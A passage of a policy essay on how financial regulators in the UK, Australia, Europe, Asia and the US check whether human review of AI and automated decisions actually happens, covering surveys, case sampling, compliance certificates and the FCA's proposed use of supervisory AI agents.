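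On 24 November 2026 the FCA added a statement on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It covers what the FCA expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents for financial services. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* that the FCA warned firms they must communicate transparently.

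Transparency supports human review because a customer who knows that an AI agent refused her refund is more likely to ask for a person. But it cannot replace review, because a bank could tell every customer that an agent had handled her case and still have nobody check the agent's decisions.

### Australia's earlier model

ASIC's 2024 review is still one of the most informative supervisory publications on human review. ASIC asked firms about particular uses of AI and could see that they meant very different things by "human in the loop". A survey with a tick box for the phrase would have recorded the same answer for all of them.

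The firms' documents also showed that nearly half of the 23 firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. An employee reviewing a model's refusals at one of those firms might not have known to look for unfair treatment.

ASIC read about human review and discussed it, but did not test it. It could have done so with a fairly small sample, for example by reading 50 decisions from each of 20 uses that supposedly had a human in the loop. Both ASIC and APRA, which supervises the soundness of Australian banks and insurers, have since called on firms to improve. APRA's remark that some assurance practices had fallen behind the technology is about firms' own checks and does not measure reviewers' performance.

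### Other supervisors

The European Central Bank's 2025 workshops with banks were also discussions, but they showed that some banks used the phrase "human in the loop" loosely.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in 2024, when it reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models and published its observations on their governance and controls. The same year, Hong Kong's monetary authority told banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stages of using generative AI with customers. That instruction is not evidence that banks do so.

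American bank examiners come much closer to testing the reviewers. Under their anti-money-laundering manual, they can sample a bank's decisions about suspicious activity, including decisions not to file a report. They then consider whether the evidence supports each decision and whether the bank recorded its reasons. If an analyst closed the alert on the car wash with the note "normal for this business", an examiner can look at the account and see whether six deposits of $9,400 were normal.

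This tests individual human decisions, but leniently, because the manual generally protects a bank that followed its procedures. Examiners therefore judge whether a decision was defensible. They do not normally calculate what share of launderers the analysts caught, which would require knowing which customers were launderers.

Supervisors have no similar tradition of publishing case tests for AI in credit. One reason may be that authorities designed anti-money-laundering examinations around the human judgement that the law requires, but often treat credit models as something technical for specialists to validate. Examiners who already read loan files to judge the quality of a bank's lending could add a few questions about what the software recommended and how the underwriter responded.

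### New York's yearly certificate

New York requires banks and certain other firms it regulates to certify each April that their transaction monitoring and sanctions filtering complied with the state's rules in the previous year. Either the board must pass a resolution or a senior officer must sign a finding. The rules require the firm to test its monitoring system before and after launch, have qualified people run it, and keep the records that support the certificate.

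Requiring an officer to sign makes a vague claim riskier, which gives the officer a reason to ask for test results and find out how many alerts are waiting. The regulator also has a particular person's statement to check later. But the certificate is still a self-report, and the officer may rely on colleagues who rely on the written procedures.

A company's certificate of compliance can be false, as a 2022 case in New York shows. The state's regulator fined Robinhood Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an American trading app, $30 million. It found that the company had too few staff for its anti-money-laundering programme and had been too slow to replace a manual monitoring system that could not cope with its volume of transactions. The company had nevertheless certified that it complied with the rules. The regulator discovered the problems by examining the company, since the certificate alone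 gave no sign of them.

New York's rule covers the monitoring programme as a whole, and a firm could comply with it while its analysts missed many launderers. A similar certificate for AI oversight would be more informative if the officer had to attach figures, such as the number of decisions people reviewed and the results of tests on the reviewers.

### Do supervisors have the staff and tools?

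The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), published at the start of the Mills Review, suggested that regulators could need deeper technical expertise and new approaches to testing and monitoring to supervise firms that use AI.

Mills proposes that the FCA use more AI itself. Under his "Agentic Supervisory Model", AI agents could sort the information that firms submit and look for patterns across many firms. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) explains that the FCA would develop its agents only as far as the consultant and approver roles, so that human supervisors remained responsible for key decisions. Firms would move from filing periodic returns towards supplying data continuously.

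The FCA appears to have accepted the idea. Rusu gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) on the day the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's summary describes the FCA as becoming an "agentic regulator" that is already building Mills's recommendations into its work.

Continuous data could make human review much easier to check. If lenders supplied the time of each referral, the documents the underwriter opened and her decision, the FCA could calculate review coverage itself. It could also spot a lender whose underwriters confirm hundreds of refusals an hour.

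But the FCA would have its own human-in-the-loop problem. Suppose an agent reads reports from 1,000 firms and passes the 50 most worrying to supervisors. Supervisors might study all 50 carefully and still miss a badly run firm whose tidy data kept it out of that group. The FCA would need to inspect some of the other 950 at random to find out what its agent was missing. Slaughter and May also question whether supervisors' capacity can keep pace with the technology.

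Staff shortages are a weaker excuse for not reading any files. If the FCA chose 30 firms at random, picked three AI systems at each that supposedly have human review, and read 60 finished cases per system, it would read 5,400 cases. At half an hour per case, that would take 2,700 hours, or less than two full-time employees for a year. Covering all 105 firms that completed the 2026 survey would take about six full-time employees for a year.

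The true cost would be higher, because the FCA would have to negotiate access to the data, protect customers' privacy and find staff who understand lending or financial crime. Firms would also dispute some of the results. The FCA would need a second sample, of automated decisions, to find mistakes in cases that never reached a reviewer. Even without that sample, it could compare firms' claims about human review with their records.
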